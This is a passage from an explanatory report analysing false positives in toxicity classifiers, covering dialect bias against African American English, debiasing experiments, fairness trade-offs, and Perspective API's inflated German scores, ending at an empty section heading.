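Toxic-bert, a widely used public classifier trained on Jigsaw's comment data, shows a similar gap. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran it on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English, a ratio of about 1.9 (Ghimire gives 1.8). For the label "identity hate", AAE scored 8.8 times as high. The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so most AAE tweets were far below any usual threshold, and a minority with high scores raised the average.

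Ghimire also reports a higher false-positive rate for AAE at every threshold between the two extremes. However, he assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so his rates measure how often tweets were flagged, and some of those flags may have been correct.

The same objection applies to the tests on everyday tweets in 2019. One group may use words that the labelling guidelines count as offensive more often than another. If p is the share of a group's tweets that are offensive under the guidelines, then:

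flag rate = FPR × (1 − p) + (1 − miss rate) × p

Flag rates alone aren't enough to determine whether a classifier has a higher false positive rate (FPR) for one group, because the share of offensive tweets may also differ between groups. Suppose a classifier flags 8.75% of one group's tweets and 17.5% of another's, and catches 80% of offensive tweets in both. If 5% of each group's tweets are offensive, the FPR is 5% for the first group and 14.2% for the second. The same flag rates would also result if the FPR were 5% for both groups, with 5% of the first group's tweets and 16.7% of the second's being offensive.

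In their 2019 audit, Sap and colleagues write that they assumed tweets are not inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. Davidson and colleagues, in an audit from the same year, say that they could not rule out real differences between the groups without reliable labels for both abuse and race.

Sap and colleagues measured false positives on the labelled test tweets, and their rates of 46.3% and 9.0% count only tweets that raters had not labelled offensive. The 46.3% is still a poor estimate of the risk on Twitter, because raters labelled nearly all the AAE tweets in that dataset offensive. When so few tweets are labelled harmless, even a well-calibrated classifier will flag many of them. Raters' mistakes about friendly AAE tweets probably have the opposite effect and make the measured rate too low.

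Harris and colleagues reply, less convincingly, that few of their tweets would be real hate speech, because they could collect only tweets that were still online years later, after Twitter had moderated them. That may be true of hate speech, but Twitter allowed swearing and missed plenty of abuse. The spam result in the Davidson audit is more suggestive, because a difference in swearing would not obviously explain why a classifier labeled AAE-aligned tweets as spam 1.9 times as often.

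The dispute is partly about what "offensive" should mean. Harris and colleagues read the Davidson dataset's category as covering any text with profanity, however harmless. On that reading, a group that swears more writes more offensive tweets, and many of the additional flags are correct. But the dataset's raters were told to judge the whole tweet in context and not to rely on any one word, however offensive. A platform that wants to stop abuse has even less reason to count a friendly swear word. By its standard, flagging "I saw his ass yesterday" is a false positive, regardless of how a dataset labels the tweet.

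### Errors judged by members of the community

The best way to settle the objection is to have AAE speakers decide which texts are harmless. Neither 2019 audit did this, nor did Harris and colleagues or Ghimire. Harris and colleagues say the field lacks a dataset of AAE writing with reliable hate-speech labels. Two more recent studies used labels from members of the community, but neither measures toxicity in ordinary AAE.

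Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion classifiers on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half with many features of AAE and half with few or none. Three African American speakers of AAE provided the reference labels for the first half, and a larger group including nine non-speakers provided them for the second. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with little or no AAE and 60% of those with a lot. These rates are high partly because Dorn and colleagues counted any score of 0.05 or more as a detection. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, had a much lower average error rate, but in the tweets with a lot of AAE it wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often and missed joy four times as often.

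Only one or two people labelled each tweet with many AAE features, so individual labels are unreliable. Lenient labelling probably does not explain the gap, though, because the AAE speakers tended to see more anger than the other raters did, which should have led to fewer false positives. Swear words and the n-word influenced the classifiers and the non-speakers more than they influenced the AAE speakers. These rates don't apply directly to toxic-comment classifiers, because an angry tweet isn't necessarily abusive, but a classifier that mistakes AAE for anger could easily mistake it for abuse as well.

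In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested guard models and general-purpose language models on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. For each post, at least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the use was reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, a false-positive rate of 100% by the community's labels. It also flagged nearly every derogatory use, so it was responding to the slurs rather than to what the writers meant.

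Results were worst for the n-word. The best score was 0.04, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and nearly all the others were negative. About 59% of all 300 posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model were more accurate than that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions.

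Definitions did not reliably help the systems distinguish reclaimed from derogatory uses. Google's ShieldGemma became more accurate when its instructions allowed reclaimed language. On average, its estimated chance of a violation fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed posts, but also by 6 points for derogatory ones. Most of the improvement came from lower estimates overall, which also make it more likely to miss real abuse. The definitions made results worse for Llama 3 and one other model.

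The test may overstate how badly the systems classify the posts. The community members had to assume that the writer belonged to their group, but the models' basic instructions did not mention this. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information about the writer, which a real moderation system usually lacks too. The sample is also small, and WildGuard was built for requests to chatbots. Most of the systems date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. There still appears to be no test of current guard models on ordinary, harmless AAE labeled by AAE speakers.

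Language models could also acquire a bias against AAE after their initial training. Developers often steer a chatbot's training with a reward model, which scores possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on AAE texts than on mainstream English ones, and often scored the AAE texts lower. The study didn't measure false positives in moderation, but developers now build guard models from language models, which could pass on such a preference.

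### Disabled accounts on Instagram

The widely repeated claim that Instagram's moderation system was 50% more likely to disable the accounts of Black users comes from a July 2020 NBC News report, based on interviews with current and former employees of Facebook, Instagram's owner. They said that in mid-2019 company researchers studied proposed rules for disabling accounts automatically and found that US users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts under these rules than those whose activity suggested they were White. According to the employees, managers told the researchers to stop studying racial bias in the system, and Instagram then introduced a slightly different version of the rules without letting them test it. The company said the researchers' method was flawed.

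The 50% difference therefore applies to rules under consideration and to race inferred from behaviour. It is a difference in how often accounts were disabled, rightly or wrongly, and the report does not say whether dialect was a cause.

A gap of that size could come from a much smaller difference in false positives on individual posts. Suppose a site disables an account after three flags, everyone posts 20 harmless comments, and errors are independent. With an FPR of 5% per comment, the site wrongly disables 7.5% of accounts. At 6%, it wrongly disables 11.5%, about 50% more, and at 10%, it wrongly disables 32%. False positives accumulate over an account's history much as they do over the chunks of a long text, so people who write only short posts can still lose their accounts.

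## Attempts to remove dialect bias from a classifier

Researchers have tried to remove dialect bias at several stages of building a classifier. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to ignore signs of AAE. Iftimie and Zinn (2020) tested the same idea on a larger language model in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, a report posted online in 2025. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried changing the training method, removing training tweets and correcting their labels. Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) used a separate classifier for AAE tweets in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*.

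| Study | Change | Training data | FPR on AAE tweets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Hide dialect | Founta | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Xia and colleagues | Hide dialect | Davidson | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Iftimie and Zinn | Hide dialect, original label mix | Founta | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Iftimie and Zinn | Hide dialect, same label mix in both dialects | Founta | 10.7% | 8.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Debiased training | Founta | 16.8% | 16.1% |
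| Zhou and colleagues | Keep only the hardest third of tweets | Founta | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Relabel AAE tweets | Founta | 16.8% | 12.7% |
| Halevy and colleagues | Separate AAE model | Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Halevy and colleagues | Separate AAE model | Four datasets pooled | 30.0% | 27.7% |

Relabelling gave the largest reduction, about a quarter. The starting rates differ because the studies used different models, cut-offs for AAE and label groupings, so the change within a row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

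All of these rates depend on crowd workers' labels. If raters wrongly called an AAE tweet offensive and a classifier learns not to flag it, that decision counts as a false negative and does not lower the measured false positive rate.

### Hiding dialect from the classifier

The method of Xia and colleagues has three parts. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers, a classifier uses those numbers to judge whether the tweet is abusive, and an "adversary" uses the same numbers to guess whether it is in AAE. The encoder and classifier first train in the ordinary way. The adversary then learns to recognise dialect, after which the encoder and classifier train again to make this quantity small:

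α × (error in judging abuse) + (1 − α) × (error of the dialect guess, measured against 0.5)

A guess of 0.5 means the adversary can't tell the dialects apart. The two kinds of training alternate for ten rounds. Xia and colleagues set α at 0.05, which puts most of the weight on hiding dialect.

On the Founta data, this lowered the FPR for AAE tweets by about 3 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.3%. The FPR also fell from 16.4% to 14.3% on 20,000 everyday tweets in AAE-aligned language, which the researchers assumed were harmless. They give no FPR for other tweets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap between dialects narrowed or the classifier just flagged fewer tweets in every dialect.

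The FPR rose on the Davidson data. Xia and colleagues point out that raters had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets toxic, which left only 49 harmless ones. With so few, the increase amounts to about two more false positives. The small test set can't be the whole explanation, because the same classifier's FPR did not fall on the 20,000 everyday tweets either, going from 23.7% to 24.3%. The training data had the same shortage of harmless AAE tweets.

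Even on good data, the adversary's accuracy fell by only a few points before the classifier began to lose its ability to detect abuse. Many of the words that reveal dialect are also words that the raters associated with abuse, so the encoder can't discard information about dialect without losing some information about abuse.

Iftimie and Zinn tried this method and a simpler variant on RoBERTa, a language model that developers often adapt for classification. They first trained on equal numbers of AAE and White-aligned tweets with their original labels, which marked more of the AAE tweets as abusive. The adversary became much worse at recognising dialect, but the false positives barely changed. When they selected tweets so that both dialects had the same mix of labels, both methods reduced the false-positive rate on AAE tweets from 10.7% to 8.6%.

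Part of that improvement may have come from the model assigning a different label. With Xia and colleagues' method, the rate at which the model wrongly labeled AAE tweets hateful rose from 1.5% to 4.4%. The benefit also disappeared when Iftimie and Zinn merged "abusive" and "hateful" into one category. A single category is closer to how moderation works, since a site has to decide whether to flag a comment.

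### Filtering tweets and correcting labels

Zhou and colleagues compared several remedies on 86,000 tweets from the Founta dataset. One was debiased training, in which two models learn together to predict the labels. A simple model uses only a tweet's estimated dialect, and a full model uses its text. The simple model accounts for whatever dialect alone can predict, so the full model should rely less on dialect. The researchers then discard the simple model. Debiased training hardly changed the FPR.

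Filtering removes tweets whose labels are too easy to predict, on the theory that classifiers learn shortcuts from them. One filter discarded tweets that simple classifiers usually got right, and had no effect on the FPR. Another used RoBERTa's confidence in each tweet's label during training. Keeping only the third of the tweets with the lowest confidence reduced the FPR to 13.7%, while keeping an easy third raised it to 19.5%. A random third gave 16.7%, so the size of the training set doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that raters' systematic mistakes about AAE are easy to predict.

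Even the best filter barely narrowed the gap between the shares of African American and White users' tweets that were flagged. Zhou and colleagues ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of African American users' tweets and 7.2% of White users' tweets, a gap of 5.4 points. When the classifier was trained on only the hardest third of the training data, the gap was 5.3 points. These rates cover all flagged tweets, not just false positives.

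The automated methods worked less well than hoped, largely because they were developed for tasks with one correct answer, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In those tasks, a classifier may learn an accidental pattern in how people wrote the questions. In toxicity data, the pattern often comes from how raters judged AAE. The methods treat those judgements as correct, so they can make dialect less useful for predicting a label but don't correct wrong labels.

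A cue that causes false positives can also be useful evidence of toxicity, so making a classifier rely less on it can lower accuracy. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to rely less on swear words. Its false positive rate on tweets containing them fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but its overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

Relabelling the training data changes what the classifier learns to treat as harmless. Zhou and colleagues assumed that a tweet should keep its label when someone rewrites it in another dialect. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, four AAE sentences paired with White-aligned versions, and had it rewrite the AAE tweets in the training data. If a classifier judged the rewritten version of a tweet labelled toxic to be harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. For example, GPT-3 turned "if I forget about yo ass" into "if I forget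 about you", and the tweet lost its toxic label.

Correcting the training data changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. It reduced the FPR to 12.7% and the gap between African American and White users' tweets to 3.7 points, the best result on both measures. F1 fell from 92.3 to 91.6, but part of that drop may reflect better classification, because the test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes that the researchers corrected in the training data.

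The result supports correcting labels, but not with this procedure. It could only change AAE labels from toxic to harmless, so it was likely to reduce flags on AAE even if the translations were poor. Changing 954 randomly chosen labels would have shown how much the translations contributed. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84%. At that rate, about 150 of the new labels would be wrong. GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE during training. Zhou and colleagues warn against using the procedure in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts instead.

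### A separate model for AAE

Halevy and colleagues used three programs in sequence. A general classifier labels every tweet as toxic or non-toxic. If the label is toxic, the dialect program built by Blodgett and colleagues estimates whether the tweet is in AAE. If the estimate is at least 0.6, a specialist classifier determines the final label. The specialist was trained first to predict missing words in unlabelled tweets from African American-aligned users, and then on the labelled AAE tweets in the usual datasets.

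The specialist classifier runs only on tweets that the general classifier flags. It can therefore remove false positives on AAE, but it can't detect abuse that the general classifier missed.

The measured benefit is very uncertain because the Founta test set had 117 AAE tweets, of which raters had labelled about 17 harmless. Averaged over ten training runs, FPR fell from 22.9% to 18.3%, a difference of less than one harmless tweet per run. On the pooled data, the system still called AAE tweets toxic 2.8 times as often as other tweets, though raters had done so about 2.6 times as often.

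Halevy and colleagues also read the 17 AAE tweets that the system misclassified in one run. They attributed six of the errors to wrong labels, five of them on tweets that raters had called toxic and the system had not flagged. The real false positives included a harmless remark about children on bikes that contained the phrase "bad ass". Two of the toxic tweets that the system missed were attacks on Black people that the dialect program had mistaken for AAE. The general classifier had flagged both, but the specialist classifier cancelled the flags. Someone could exploit this by writing racist abuse in imitation AAE.

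None of the debiasing experiments in this section appears to report results by text length, and most used only tweets. Length could matter a lot for a system that depends on identifying dialect. The dialect program often misidentifies AAE on web pages, so a long comment could easily go to the wrong classifier. Researchers could check for this by testing each remedy within length ranges, much as Dixon and colleagues balanced their training data.

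### Penalising gaps between groups

During training, a program tries to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures its errors. A developer can add a penalty for treating groups differently. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, used this form:

loss = overall error + λ × (error on group 1 − error on group 2)²

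A larger λ puts more weight on equality. On the Davidson dataset, an ordinary classifier based on the language model BERT was correct on 84.5% of AAE tweets and 90.4% of tweets in standard American English. With the penalty, the figures were 87.3% and 87.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.3% because the classifier improved on AAE tweets by about as much as it got worse on standard American English tweets, which were more numerous.

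Equal accuracy is weak evidence about false positives here. Raters had labelled 8,725 of the 9,027 AAE tweets toxic, leaving only 302 harmless. If the test data had the same proportions, an accuracy of 87.3% would be possible with no false positives and a miss rate of 13.2%, or with every harmless tweet flagged and a miss rate of 9.7%. The main results don't include FPRs. The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on this dataset was already more accurate on AAE tweets, so a penalty on the accuracy gap could have made it less accurate on those tweets without reducing its false positives. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of biased labels but take the labels as given.

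Another penalty, MinDiff, discourages a model from giving the two groups different distributions of scores. Halevy and colleagues tested it on the Founta data and measured an FPR of 8.2% for AAE, lower than their own system's. But the MinDiff classifiers missed 53% of the toxic AAE tweets, while their system missed 1.6%. The MinDiff results varied so widely between runs that some classifiers must have flagged almost nothing.

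### Equal error rates or equal precision

Even with perfect labels, a developer usually can't make every error measure equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why for programs that predict whether defendants will commit another crime. The arithmetic applies equally to toxic-comment classifiers. If p is the share of a group's texts that are abusive, and precision is the share of flags that are right, then:

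FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of abuse and has a precision of 80% in two groups that differ in how much abuse they write.

| | 10% of texts abusive | 20% of texts abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Abusive texts flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 1,600 of 2,000 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 200 of 9,000 | 400 of 8,000 |
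| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 2.2% | 5.0% |

The second group has twice as many correct flags, so at equal precision it also has twice as many wrong ones. Because it has fewer harmless texts, its FPR is higher. If the classifier instead had an FPR of 2.2% in both groups and still caught 80% of abuse, precision would be 80% in the first group and 90% in the second. Unless the classifier makes no mistakes, precision, FPR and the share of abuse caught can all be equal across the groups only when p is equal.

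The choice between the false positive rate (FPR) and precision depends on whether flagged posts are removed or sent to a moderator. The FPR matters more to people whose harmless posts are removed, while moderators can use precision to see how much of their reviewing is wasted.

A site can equalise error rates by setting a separate threshold for each group, but this may help nobody. In a simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), lowering the threshold for the group with the lower false positive rate raised its rate to 26.9%, matching the other group's. This gave more people in that group a false positive without reducing the number in the other group.

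A group's FPR can also fall without anyone being better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes this point about defendants, and it applies to comments too. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 of a group's 1,000 harmless comments. If members then post another 1,000 comments saying "good morning" and the classifier flags none of them, the FPR falls from 10% to 5%, but the same 100 comments are still hidden.

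The conflict between these goals does not justify a gap that comes from biased labels. In practice, p is the share of texts that raters have labelled abusive. Suppose 10% of texts are abusive in both groups, but raters also mistake 1,000 harmless texts in the second group for abuse. Its measured p is then 20%, and the table above looks the same. If the classifier also flags 80% of the mislabelled texts, only 800 of the second group's 2,000 flagged texts are actually abusive. Its real precision is 40%, and its real FPR is 1,200 out of 9,000, or 13.3%. This FPR is six times the first group's, even though the two groups have equal precision when measured against the raters' labels.

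Halevy and colleagues report that raters labelled 84% of AAE tweets and 26% of other tweets in the Founta data as toxic. With those labels, a classifier with equal precision and equal miss rates for both groups would have an FPR about 15 times as high for AAE tweets. Before developers use this arithmetic to defend a higher FPR, they need evidence from raters who understand the dialect that the difference in abuse is real.

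### Labels from the affected community

Majority voting can discard the judgement of the people who understand a remark best. If 13% of available raters belong to the relevant community and five random raters label each post, community members will be the majority on fewer than 2% of posts.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected toxicity ratings for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people, Muslims and women. Three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated each post. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts, more often because outsiders called a post toxic that members considered harmless than the reverse. The pattern differed between groups, and for posts about Asian people, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised.

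To test toxicity detection directly, Suvarna and colleagues then trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different labels and compared its results with the judgements of group members.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Majority of both | 74.9% |
| Group members | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the dataset, regardless of whose labels were used. The test set had 669 posts, so the difference between the models trained on members' labels and on pooled labels is about two posts, and between those trained on members' and on outsiders' labels about 19. The test also used members' labels as the correct answers, which favours the model trained on them. This is reasonable if the purpose is to reflect the community's view, but the result is not independent evidence that the view is right.

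The study doesn't measure false positives on AAE. Its posts are machine-generated statements about groups, not writing by their members, and its main results are accuracy figures. Developers can compare group members' ratings with outsiders' ratings, but the training labels reduce each side's three ratings to a single answer, which hides disagreement within a community.

Some posts came with an invented comment before and after them, which made the text longer. The ordinary Llama model's accuracy fell from 64.3% on the whole test set to 59.2% on these posts, while the accuracy of the model trained on members' labels fell only from 75.2% to 74.5%. This is the closest any of these studies comes to a result on length, but it doesn't isolate length, because the extra comments also changed what a post meant, and raters sometimes changed their labels after seeing them.

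### Adjusting a language model's internal state

Recent work on dialect bias focuses on general-purpose language models. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) examines bias in how models rate 12 traits from pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in standard English. The bias was stronger when a model saw both versions together. The paper proposes further training to reduce the bias, but its experiment did not test moderation.

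*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a method that needs no further training. As a language model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a list of numbers. The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of tweets through a model, one version in AAE and the other in standard English, and averaged the difference between the two lists at each layer. This gave them a "dialect direction". They then disrupted the model's reading of AAE features and restored one layer at a time, to find the four layers that did most to make it continue AAE text in AAE. When the model is in use, a program adjusts those layers:

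new state = old state + strength × layer weight × dialect direction

The researchers tested six models on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share of pairs in which both versions received the same label rose from 74% to 86%. The other models improved by 4 to 14 points, and none exceeded 86%. The models also became more likely to continue AAE text in AAE instead of "correcting" it to standard English, as they often had before.

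Nobody appears to have tested this method on moderation, and these results don't show that it would work there. The adjustment moves the model's internal state towards the one it has when reading AAE. That suits a model that should write in AAE, but in a guard model that associates AAE with abuse, it could raise the score of a harmless comment. A developer would have to measure the FPR on harmless AAE with the adjustment in each direction, and check that the model still catches abuse. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

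## Perspective API across languages, and its closure

Perspective scores comments in 18 languages. A site that receives comments in several languages may use the same threshold for all of them, but this is fair only if harmless comments score about the same in each language, and they appear to score much higher in German.

At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, some of them for comments on the websites of the *New York Times* and Vox Media. Researchers also used it widely. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it and sorted 223 of them by use. Of these, 83 used Perspective as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 used it to test language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter training text.

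### One model for many languages

Jigsaw at first trained a separate model for each language. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single multilingual model, which Jigsaw launched on 9 December 2021 to support ten new languages. The launch did not affect the languages Perspective already covered, though Jigsaw planned to move them to the new model over time.

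The new model reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store it, and learns to group them into blocks of one to four instead of using a fixed list of tokens. This helps with misspellings and with comments that mix languages. On comments with at least a quarter of their text in each of two languages, its AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.72 for the older models, some of which were used on languages they did not support.

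Because the model reads text as bytes, the effect of comment length could differ between languages. During its initial training, the model read at most 512 bytes at a time. An unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter two, and a Hindi or Chinese character three. If the live service kept that limit, it would read about 500 characters of an English comment but only about 170 characters, or roughly 30 words, of a Hindi one. Lees and colleagues don't report tests of this.

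The labelled training data had 38 million records in 18 languages, with far more in English than in any other language. AUC was 0.977 for English, 0.974 for Chinese, 0.908 for Arabic and 0.819 for Indonesian. This means a random harmless comment scored higher than a random abusive one about 2% of the time in English and 18% in Indonesian. Some identity words also inflated scores. In Japanese and Korean, harmless template sentences containing the word for "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences without it at least half the time.

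These AUC figures don't show whether one threshold suits every language, because each is calculated from comments in a single language. There is also no figure for German. For this comparison, Lees and colleagues used English and a set of languages that did not yet have a production-quality Perspective model.

### German tweets and their translations

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compared Perspective's scores for German with its scores for other languages. The study started with 2.67 million tweets from 11 European countries, drawn from random moments between 2018 and 2021. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, where most of the tweets were in German, and 0.023 in the other countries.

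Nogara and colleagues also used translation to test whether people in German-speaking countries simply write more toxic tweets. In a set of 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the median toxicity score fell from 0.132 to 0.012 after machine translation into English.

A translation program can also make a text milder, for example by leaving out slang or swear words. To check for this, the researchers translated Italian tweets into English and found that they scored almost the same, so translation did not lower scores in general. They also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English and report similar results, but give no figures. The second check is more convincing, because dropping swear words would not make a tweet score higher after translation into German.

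To estimate the effect on moderation, Nogara and colleagues took 10,000 of the German tweets and counted how many a site would remove at different thresholds. At 0.7, the threshold they say Jigsaw recommended, the site would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Across all the thresholds tested, the median increase was 430%, or about 5.3 times as many removals. The results were similar for users, each judged by the average score of their tweets.

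The paper does not give the counts behind these ratios. If 20 of the 10,000 English versions scored above 0.7, for example, about 200 of the German ones would, which is still only 2% of the tweets. Nobody labelled the tweets, so the study cannot show how many of the extra flags are false positives. Some may be correct, if Perspective missed abuse in the English versions.

Scores for Wikipedia articles are better evidence about harmless text. Nogara and colleagues scored the opening summaries of 12,279 articles that exist in both German and English. Such summaries are rarely abusive, yet the German ones scored significantly higher. But scores were generally low in both languages, so few summaries would have exceeded a normal threshold.

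The study reports no control for text length. Length is unlikely to explain the result for tweets, because a tweet and its translation have the same content and usually a similar length, yet the median changed elevenfold. The Wikipedia comparison is weaker in this respect because different people write the German and English summaries, which can differ in length as well as content. The study also gives no results by length, so the German bias could vary with tweet length.

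Nogara and colleagues also conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets, but this doesn't follow from their evidence. They found that the gap between the German and English scores rose with the German score (a correlation of 0.9). Most of the English versions scored close to zero, so the gap is almost exactly the German score, and the two are bound to rise together.

### What might have caused the German scores

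Scores in other languages formed a smooth curve, but in German a few values, identical to eight decimal places, came up repeatedly. The ten most common values made up more than 10% of all scores. This looks more like a technical fault than an effect of training on biased labels.

Nogara and colleagues found that neither letters such as "ä" and "ö" nor particular words explained the spikes. Tweets with these letters had a median of 0.08 and those without had 0.07, and Swedish, which also uses the letters, had no spikes. The words most typical of the affected tweets were ordinary ones such as "nicht" ("not") and "die" ("the"), and tweets without them had the same spikes.

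Nogara and colleagues attribute the bias to Perspective's multilingual model, but it may have come from an older German model. German probably kept its own model in 2021, since Lees and colleagues did not include it among the languages that still lacked a good one. Jigsaw could have switched German to the multilingual model before Nogara and colleagues collected their scores in September 2022 and late 2023, but neither paper mentions a switch. The spikes appeared in both years, so the fault lasted at least a year.

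German has many speakers and plenty of text, and Perspective's training data included it, so scarce data can't be the only reason that harmless text in some languages gets high scores. More German data might not have helped if the fault lay in how the system produced its scores.

Perspective can also score abuse too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. At a threshold of 0.7, Hindi speakers would get less protection from that insult, while German speakers would have more of their comments flagged.

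### One threshold or one for each language

Suppose, as an invented example, that scores for harmless and abusive comments each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that every comment scores 0.15 higher in language B than in language A.

| | Language A, threshold 0.5 | Language B, threshold 0.5 | Language B, threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless comments | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
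| Average score, abusive comments | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUC within the language | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| FPR | 2.3% | 30.9% | 2.3% |
| Miss rate | 15.9% | 0.6% | 15.9% |

The classifier ranks comments equally well in both languages, but with a single threshold it is 13 times as likely to flag a harmless comment in language B as one in language A. Raising the threshold for B by 0.15 makes both error rates equal. A site that rents the classifier and can't retrain it can still make this change.

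To set such a threshold, a site needs comments from its own traffic in each language, labeled by speakers of that language. If it wants an FPR of 2%, it can choose the score that 98% of the harmless comments fall below. With 1,000 harmless comments, the true FPR would probably be between about 1% and 3%. With 100, the threshold would depend on only the two highest scores, and the true rate could easily be 5%.

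Measuring the miss rate takes much more work because abuse is rare. If 1% of comments are abusive, speakers would have to read about 10,000 random comments to find 100 abusive ones. A site that can't afford this can still limit false positives without any labels. Harmless comments that the classifier flags can't outnumber all the comments it flags, so:

FPR ≤ flag rate / (1 − p)

where p is the share of comments that are abusive. If the site flags 2% of comments in a language and at most 5% are abusive, the FPR can't exceed 2.1%. The drawback is that the site doesn't know how much abuse it misses.

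A separate threshold corrects scores that are too high or too low overall, but it can't correct poor ranking. In Indonesian, where Perspective's AUC was 0.819, any threshold low enough to catch most abuse would also flag many harmless comments. The German spikes also limit which FPRs a site can choose. If 3% of harmless comments have exactly the same score, a threshold has to flag all of them or none.

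The site also has to identify each comment's language, which is difficult when comments are short or mix languages. If length affects the scores too, the site may need a separate threshold for each combination of language and length. With 18 languages and four length ranges, 1,000 harmless comments per combination would total 72,000 comments. If the provider updates its model, the site has to check every threshold again.

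### Five commercial services tested in English

Nogara and colleagues tested only Perspective, so their study doesn't show whether other commercial services have the same problem with German. The largest audit of such services doesn't answer this either, because all its test data was in English. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, between March and August 2024. (David Hartmann is also the lead author of *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*.)

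The table shows results on two of the four test sets. Civil Comments texts average 48 words, and HateXplain posts are shorter.

| Service | FPR, Civil Comments | Miss rate, Civil Comments | FPR, HateXplain | Miss rate, HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
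| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

All five services had a lower FPR on the longer comments, and the researchers suggest that length helped. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the two test sets also come from different sources and use different labels. For Civil Comments, the researchers kept only comments on which all the raters agreed, which removes the hardest cases. A fair test would compare short and long comments from the same collection.

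Google's service flagged harmless text most often. In ToxiGen, a third test set, it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have flagged at least 185 harmless statements. Perspective's FPR on ToxiGen was only 1.2%, but it missed 75.4% of the hateful statements, which are mostly machine-written and free of slurs.

The threshold was again part of the problem. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, but its accuracy was only 62%, where guessing would get 50%. A lower threshold would probably have caught much more of the hate but also produced some more false positives. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

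The researchers also read 928 false positives to look for the cause of each. Dialect, including AAE, accounted for 1% to 7% of the causes they recorded, depending on the service. These are shares of errors, not error rates, so they depend on how much dialect the test sets contained. A service could wrongly flag most of the AAE it receives, and dialect would still account for a small share of its errors if AAE were rare in the data.

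### Unannounced updates and the closure

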